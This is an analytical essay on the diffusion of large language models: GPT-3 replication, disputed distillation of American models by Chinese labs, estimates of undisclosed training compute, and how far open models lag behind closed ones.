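He therefore lists publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up the followers. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Interest surged when users began posting demonstrations on Twitter, not when the paper appeared.

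He also estimates that GPT-3 arrived eleven months earlier than experts would have expected (5 to 17), but this is a weighted average of three very different figures. One trend in training compute implied that GPT-3 was 25 months early, and another implied two months. The third figure, twelve months, comes from a single researcher's offhand remark. The estimate supports little beyond the view that GPT-3 came as a surprise.

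Second, some developers had sponsored compute. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, let EleutherAI train GPT-NeoX-20B for free. French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million worth of support to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer. Third, developers could use open software. In 2019, Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a set of programs for training large models across many chips. Developers used its code for OPT-175B, Jurassic-1, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B.

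Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way such pieces add up. At first, one developer has a closed model and nobody else has everything needed to build one. Other developers then publish datasets, smaller models, software and training methods, each of which fills a gap for the next developer. For example, OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia's researchers and their partners worked out how to train models of that size efficiently and published the method. Meta could build on their code without OpenAI's help.

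EleutherAI copied GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, from OpenAI's paper, and Cottier thinks this saved it a month (0 to 3 months). He estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters of such a model saves a follower 8% of the compute cost (1% to 20%). Missing code delayed a small group more than a big company, setting back GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (1 to 6 months) and OPT-175B by two weeks (1 to 6 weeks). A developer that withholds only the weights may slow its rivals less than it expects.

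### Could somebody have done it sooner?

Cottier counts GPT-NeoX as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3. A member of EleutherAI objected that the group could have replicated GPT-3 but chose not to. This is hard to check because the free compute EleutherAI had earlier received from Google wasn't enough for a model of that size, and it is unclear how much more CoreWeave would have provided. If the objection is right, the 23 months partly reflect how long it took for someone with the means to replicate GPT-3 to want to do so.

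The history of OPT-175B supports the same conclusion. Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out another four months later, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Meta therefore can't have started until more than 16 months after GPT-3 was published. It may have benefited from waiting, because chips and software improved in the meantime. Still, the 23-month gap is a poor estimate of how long a determined and well-funded developer would have needed. The 78 days are a closer estimate, though they leave out the time Meta had already spent assembling its staff and computers.

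### The cost of using a model

Cottier also compared the cost of building a model with the cost of using it. Running BLOOM independently for a day would produce about 150 million English words for $240 of compute, compared with $4,000 for the same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers. Generating as much text as 1% of a year's tweets would cost $160,000 ($88,000–260,000). A coding assistant for a million programmers would cost $2 million ($260,000–8.4 million).

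From these cases, he estimated that the "largest viable deployment" would cost $2.6 million, about a fifth of the cost of development (10% to 68%). He concluded that anyone who wants to limit the spread of models should concentrate on development. The fraction depends heavily on the project used for comparison, since $2.6 million is about 5% of GPT-3's total compute cost and 43% of OPT-175B's.

The estimate is more convincing for a single disinformation campaign than for a popular product, because a developer pays for training once, while the cost of use rises with every customer. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, describes Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Within days, the company ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new users.

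### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less openly. He was 65% confident that Google would release the weights of fewer of its best language models. Both forecasts look right. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training compute, which the GPT-3 paper had given, and Google has not released the weights of its Gemini models. Anthropic, now also among the leaders, restricts some models further. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the general public can't use Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

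Several followers chose to publish their weights instead. DeepSeek released the weights of its main models, and Moonshot promised those of Kimi K3 for 27 July 2026. The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a number of benchmarks but trailed the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, pointed out that many of these results came from Moonshot and that outsiders couldn't fully check them until they had the weights. Cottier's forecasts didn't cover this group of developers, and he listed the publication strategy of emerging developers as a subject for further research.

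He did expect models at GPT-3's level to spread faster, and by Epoch AI's counts they did. The cost of compute also fell. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model puts the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

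| Final run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Cost of GPT-3's compute at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $12 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | about $530,000 |

At DeepSeek's rate, Motif 3's pre-training in 2026 would have cost about $1.7 million. Cottier estimates that Meta paid that much for OPT-175B, but Motif 3 used about three times GPT-3's compute. These comparisons are rough, since DeepSeek's figure is a rental price and excludes earlier experiments. They also understate how far the price of a given capability fell, because newer models perform better with the same amount of computation.

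Cottier thought that the high cost of training and the lack of published weights had together limited the spread of GPT-3-like models. Neither limit remains for models of that class. The strongest models are still very expensive to train and their weights are still closed, but developers trying to catch up can buy access to the models.

### Distillation as a shortcut

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and stores the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. A customer who buys access to the teacher gets only text, but that is enough to train a student. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

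The accusations began with DeepSeek. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. In *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks* (2025), the investment specialist Johnny Zou noted that OpenAI had presented no evidence and that, to prove its case, it might have to reveal how it trained its own models. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that OpenAI had much of a legal claim even if DeepSeek had used its data. Media companies and authors were meanwhile suing OpenAI for training on their work.

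A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The evidence came from traffic that Anthropic saw on its own service. Coordinated accounts sent thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skills, such as coding and using software tools. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

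If Anthropic has described the data correctly, ordinary use is an unlikely explanation. But the company published only a summary, not the underlying logs, so outsiders have to trust its account, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. None of the three firms had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the accusation.

The volume of data also limits how much distillation can explain. If each of Moonshot's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the 12.5 trillion on which Motif trained its model. That is far too little to replace pre-training on general text, so a developer that distils this way still needs a strong model of its own to start from. The data could still matter a lot in later phases, when a developer trains the model on particular tasks. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that it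 could use the grades as rewards in training.

### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He described an internal platform that could switch between several access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained Nvidia chips covered by American export restrictions.

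Kratsios described this information but didn't publish it in his post. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the authorities were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in its model's output, and another model trained on that output may pick it up. A watermark would be good evidence if others could test for it, but Bessent was speaking about Chinese models in general, not about K3.

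The best public evidence came from outside the government. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, then analysed the model's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, The Insider reports. This suggests that the training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there. The web contains plenty of text written by Claude, which a developer can collect without an Anthropic account. The name "Claude" also doesn't show which version of the model the text came from.

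Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July, according to Hamit. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also called distillation common in both countries. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

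The ministry also pointed to how little time passed between the American and Chinese releases, and Hamit reports that some industry experts raised the same objection. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. A developer could hardly have collected the data, pre-trained a model of K3's size on it and tested the result in that time, which is a good reason to doubt that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities.

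But Fable could still have played a smaller role. Moonshot could have added its answers in the last weeks of training, and MiniMax's switch shows how quickly a company that already has accounts can start training on a new model's answers. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models for much longer, as Anthropic had alleged in February. Kratsios said that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, which would be true even if Fable had contributed very little.

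Anthropic's September report adds some support to Kratsios's claim. It describes attacks by seven Chinese laboratories since February and mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so the model was presumably Fable. However, the existence of a distillation campaign doesn't show how much the resulting model gained from it.

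Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies, according to the broadcaster WDEZ. This method is harder to spot than bulk queries because real people wrote the questions, so the traffic looks like normal use. Anthropic said the largest campaign was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

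In the same month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted. The news site CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation is "the core" of these companies' AI strategy and not just a supplement.

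Such large campaigns would show that the companies valued the data, but whether it was the core of their strategy depends on how much worse their models would be without it. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher model's answers and compare the scores. Only the companies have the data to do that for K3 or its rivals.

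## Counting the developers of the largest models in 2026

By 2022, most developers with a model of GPT-3's size had published its parameter and training token counts, so anyone could estimate the compute by multiplying them. The leading American laboratories no longer publish these figures. OpenAI stopped with GPT-4 in 2023, and the sizes of its GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are also undisclosed. Researchers who compare their models with closed ones have to leave gaps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, lists total parameters for every open model in one table of test results but leaves them blank for the three closed ones.

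Outsiders therefore know less about the leading companies than about their followers. Any count of the developers of the largest models has to rely on estimates for the leading companies, which everyone would include.

### How to estimate compute that a developer keeps secret

Epoch AI keeps a public list of models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, a hundred times the GPT-3-class line. To find candidates, its researchers went through recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and several leaderboards, two of them focused on China. They picked out models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above or just below 10^25 FLOP. They then estimated each model's training compute, using methods that depended on what the developer had revealed.

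Calculating training compute directly requires the parameter count and the amount of training text. Meta published both for Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model, and the result is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Without these figures, the researchers multiply the number of chips by the training time and the speed the chips probably sustained, which gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Sometimes they have only the training cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch AI converts into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

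When even these details are missing, the researchers estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, which shows how much compute a model typically needs to reach a given score. They then read off an estimate for each benchmark on which the model in question has a score, and take the median. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same score, so including older models would make the estimates too high. The researchers therefore fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

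To test the method, they left out one model with known compute at a time and estimated it from the rest. On average the estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Four of the results show what can happen:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
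| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

An error of a factor of 1.9 would have put Qwen2.5-72B on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek-V2 performed unusually well for its training compute, so estimating its compute from its scores gave a figure that was much too high. The same bias affects any model newer than those used to fit the curve, so Epoch AI didn't use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

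The method also fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they write long intermediate text before they answer, so their scores reflect computation during use as well as in training. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 but includes it because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the chips for training on that scale.

### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

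Epoch AI's list contains 33 models. Grouping them by developer gives twelve organisations.

| Developer | Country | Models on the list | Highest estimate (FLOP) | Precision of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | low |
| Google | US | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | low |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | speculative |
| xAI | US | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | high |
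| Meta | US | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | high |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | low |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | low |
| Inflection | US | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) | high |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) | high |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) | high |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) | high |
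| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) | low |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch AI has no high-precision estimate for any of them. For eight of the 19, all from OpenAI or Google, it has no number at all. Counting only models with high-precision estimates would leave seven developers, including Inflection and Huawei but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A useful count therefore has to accept rough figures for the leaders.

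Errors in the estimates matter more at the bottom of the list. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are included because of models at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a small correction could remove any of them. Without these three, the count is nine. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and below the threshold. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which the company had directly reported as using that much compute.

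The count could also be too low. Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. It counts only models that developers have disclosed, so it would miss a large model used only internally. It also counts several versions built on one model as a single model.

The count of twelve also includes every developer that has ever passed a fixed threshold. The number with a frontier-scale model is smaller and depends on the cut-off. If a model counts when its training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest on the list, Grok-3, then five developers qualify, all of them American: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Google qualifies only through Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model from 2023, because Epoch AI has no figures for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. With a factor of three, only xAI remains.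 Claude Opus 4 misses that cut-off by about 2%, but the estimate of its compute could be off by a factor of three, and a ranking of the leaders by compute is unreliable when the margins are this small.

The list stops in mid-2025. Its newest entries include Claude Opus 4, and Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch AI wrote that model's entry. A copy of Epoch AI's database on DataHub, dated 19 March 2026, has columns for models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP and for those that may be, but the site gives no total for either group. DataHub lists about 1,600 rows for the file of frontier models, but these are probably lines of text rather than models, since long notes run over several lines. It lists over 21,000 rows for Epoch AI's whole database, which had some 3,700 models in 2025. Readers can get a newer count by filtering the data by the FLOP columns and counting the names.

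### The largest models with published sizes

The sizes of open models are easier to establish, because a developer that releases the weights can hardly hide how many there are. The table below covers prominent open models of late 2026. The rows for the DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai models are second-hand, taken from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The other sizes come from the developers. The last column uses the 6 × N × D rule to calculate how many training tokens each model would need to reach 10^25 FLOP.

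| Model (developer) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 34 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, France) | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% | 32 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi, China) | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2% | 40 trillion |
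| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% | 42 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek, China) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | 104 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% | 72 trillion |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, US) | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, US) | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, US) | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | – |

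Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 4 in its documentation, while press reports at the launch gave 49 billion. The 6% difference doesn't matter for any comparison here.

At least four companies have therefore released a model with about a trillion parameters or more. It is much less clear whether any of these models belongs on a list like Epoch AI's. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for Kimi K3, the rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, K3 would be over it. The other models in the table would need at least twice as many tokens as K2 to reach the threshold. Their developers may well have used that many, but the parameter counts don't show whether they did.

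The open model with the most parameters, Moonshot's K3, may not be the one trained with the most compute. To match the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, Moonshot would have had to pre-train K3 on about 61 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1-405B has a seventh as many parameters as K3, but it uses all of them on every token.

Readers can check K3's size for themselves. Moonshot's model card lists 93 layers, of which one is dense and 92 contain 896 experts each. Each expert takes in a list of 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. An expert of the type named on the card normally consists of three tables with those dimensions, so the experts should have this many parameters:

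3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 × 10^12

A token passes through 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, so it uses about 49 billion of these parameters. The card lists 104 billion active parameters, so about 55 billion must be in parts that every token uses, such as attention. Adding those 55 billion to the parameters in all the experts gives 2.78 trillion, which rounds to Moonshot's figure.

Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026, together with a technical report, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Outsiders have since used the published design in their research. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how models are built, adds K3 to its data and calls it the largest open-weight release up to then. Moonshot's launch post describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.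 Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion parameters in 2021, but nobody outside Alibaba could download it.

Size also stays the same when a developer trains a finished model further. Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it has the same 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. The company says it used far more compute on post-training, the phase after pre-training on general text. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. By Epoch AI's rule for versions of one model, K3.1 Pro wouldn't add to the count, and it doesn't add a developer.

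### Estimating Mistral Large 4 from its chips

Mistral is a good test of the hardware method because reporters have most of the inputs. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company trained the model from scratch in two months on about 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Gerke's *Large 4* gives Mistral's figure as 3,800 GPUs. The distinction between chips and GPUs matters because Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell as a unit that combines one ordinary processor with two GPUs, so 4,000 units would mean 8,000 GPUs and twice the compute.

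The formula is:

training compute = GPUs × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The remaining inputs are assumptions. Each GPU has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia specifies for 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice, is 30%, close to the 28% that Google's chips averaged on Switch Transformer. The final training run takes up the full two months, counted as 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds.

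4,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.30 × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This puts Mistral Large 4 above the 10^25 line, but the next table shows how easily that placement changes. The last column gives the number of training tokens each estimate implies, calculated by dividing the compute by six times the 52 billion active parameters.

| Assumptions | Compute (FLOP) | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|
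| As above | 1.6 × 10^25 | 50 trillion |
| 3,800 GPUs | 1.5 × 10^25 | 47 trillion |
| Utilisation of 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 33 trillion |
| Utilisation of 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 66 trillion |
| 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed | 3.1 × 10^25 | 100 trillion |
| Final run takes only 30 of the 60 days | 7.8 × 10^24 | 25 trillion |
| 3,800 GPUs, 20%, 30 days | 4.9 × 10^24 | 16 trillion |
| 4,000 GPUs, 40%, 60 days, 8-bit arithmetic | 4.1 × 10^25 | 133 trillion |

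The highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest. Choosing one press report over the other changes the estimate by only 5%, but the number format, which is not given in either report, can double it. Most of the uncertainty comes from factors other than the chip count, which is known to within a few hundred and can make an estimate of this kind look more precise than it is.

The implied token counts help narrow the range. The highest estimate requires 133 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2, which seems implausible for Mistral. The lowest requires about as many as K2 used. Something between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP seems most likely, so Mistral Large 4 could be above or below the line. If Mistral published the token count, the other assumptions would be unnecessary.

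These figures also leave out some later training. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and, Clubic reports, planned to continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, until it released the weights. The total is therefore somewhat higher than the estimate for the two months. The total matters legally because the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that Mistral doesn't state the model's classification in its documents.

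Mistral reported using 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips to train its previous model, Mistral Large 3. Without a duration, the chip count gives little indication of how much computation the training took. At 30% utilisation and about 10^15 operations a second per chip, Mistral would have needed around 130 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The newer cluster could do it in 39 days. It has a third more chips but is more than three times as fast, so a count of chips alone would miss most of the change.

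### What a trillion parameters meant in 2021 and means now

Switch-C, which Google released in 2021, has 1.6 trillion parameters. That is more than Mistral Large 4, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 have, and about as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Total parameter counts understate how much open models have grown in the more than five years since Switch-C, as the other columns of the table below show.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights |
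|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C (January 2021) | 1.6 trillion | about 1.6 billion | unpublished | 8.2 × 10^22 | open |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (June 2021) | 1.75 trillion | unpublished | unpublished | unknown | unclear |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 (rule) | open |

The figures for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has about a third fewer parameters than Switch-C but uses some 20 times as many on each token, and by these figures Moonshot used 36 times as much compute to train it. Switch-C fell short of the GPT-3-class line, while K2 took more than nine times as much compute as GPT-3. K2's training compute was also roughly 500 times that of M6-T, Alibaba's trillion-parameter model of May 2021.

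In 2021, a trillion-parameter model mostly showed that its developer could store that many parameters. A company that announces one today has usually trained it on trillions of tokens and made it available for outsiders to download and test. Neither is guaranteed, so it is still worth asking how many of the parameters are active and how many tokens the model was trained on.

The total hardly grew for so long partly because developers used their extra compute for things other than making models larger. Moonshot's technical report on K3, as summarised in genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, describes two ways to use it: training larger models on more text before release, or doing reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer when in use. Over the previous two years, open developers had made fast progress on the second, but most of their models had stayed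 near a trillion parameters. This argument favours Moonshot, which wanted K3 to break with the pattern, but the sizes in the late-2026 table support it.

Downloading a model has also become easier in one respect, because the weights can be stored in less space. Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones. If all 2.8 trillion parameters are in that format, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, less than half of what Switch-C needs at two bytes per parameter. Some downloadable models still have licences that restrict commercial use. Under K3.1 Pro's licence, a company that sells the model as a service and has revenue above $20 million a year needs an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but offering Large 4 as a service requires a commercial licence from the company.

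### Who left and who entered

Six of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list had announced a model of GPT-3's size or compute by 2022: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and Zhipu. DeepMind had too, but it is counted as part of Google, which merged its laboratories in 2023. The other six developers, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance and Aramco, were new within about three years.

It is harder to say which developers have stopped building models this large. BigScience was a single project that ended once it had produced BLOOM. Inflection stopped in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, although its models keep it on a list of every developer that has passed the threshold. BAAI still publishes models but has turned to smaller ones and to agents. Alibaba isn't on the list, but it clearly hasn't stopped. Qwen2.5-72B was only a fifth below the threshold,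 and the company has released much larger Qwen models since.

In its search up to mid-2025, Epoch AI found no model from Naver, Yandex, AI21 Labs, Inspur or Baidu that it was prepared to place above 10^25 FLOP. These companies may have chosen smaller models for their own languages or customers, or trained a large one without publishing enough for Epoch AI to estimate its training compute. Microsoft is also missing from the list, even though Epoch AI reviewed its releases closely because it owns so many chips. A company with enough hardware can evidently still be absent if it uses its chips for other things, such as serving OpenAI's models.

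Turnover is even greater among developers that publish their models' sizes. Of the five such companies in the late-2026 table, only Z.ai had a GPT-3-class model by 2022. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral were founded in 2023. Xiaomi was one of the companies working with BAAI when BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, and five years later it has its own trillion-parameter model.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also became prominent without crossing Epoch AI's compute threshold. By the 6 × N × D rule, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about a third of the compute needed to reach it. Neither company is among the twelve, yet much of the industry was using their models as a reference point. A count based on compute in 2025 would have left out two of the most important developers for anyone looking for a model to download.

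## Measuring how far the followers are behind

Training compute is a poor guide to how close a follower is to the leaders, as the cases of DeepSeek and Moonshot show. Researchers compare test scores instead, and usually express the difference as a lag in months. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, published estimates of the lag range from two to eight months, mostly because they use different tests.

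### How scores become months

To calculate a lag, take the follower's score, find the date on which a leading model first reached it, and subtract that date from the follower's release date. As a formula, which yaroslavvb (2026) gives in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, this is:

lag = D − T

D is the follower's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) scored at least as high as the follower.

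The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150.00, in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 153.45, on 18 November 2025. K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so it was about five months behind.

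The lag keeps growing until a better open model comes out. By 28 May, K2.6 would have been 191 days behind, or more than six months, even though its score had not changed. Lags measured only on release day therefore understate how far behind the followers usually are. Epoch AI avoids this by calculating the lag for every day of a period and averaging the results.

The scores are also uncertain. K2.6's true ECI could plausibly lie anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes Gemini 3 Pro's score. The lag on release day depends on which closed model is the first to count as better:

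| First closed model to count as better than Kimi K2.6 | ECI | Release date | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.72 | 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.28 | 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

Ignoring a difference of just over two points would halve the lag.

### Four months on a broad index

Epoch AI's main estimate is that open models were four months behind closed ones on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates every score, and leniently counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

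The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so four months seems to understate the followers' lag. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

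In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. The three-month figure was an average over almost three years, so the later estimate of four months doesn't show that the gap is widening.

### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag in cybersecurity for two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

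AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier.

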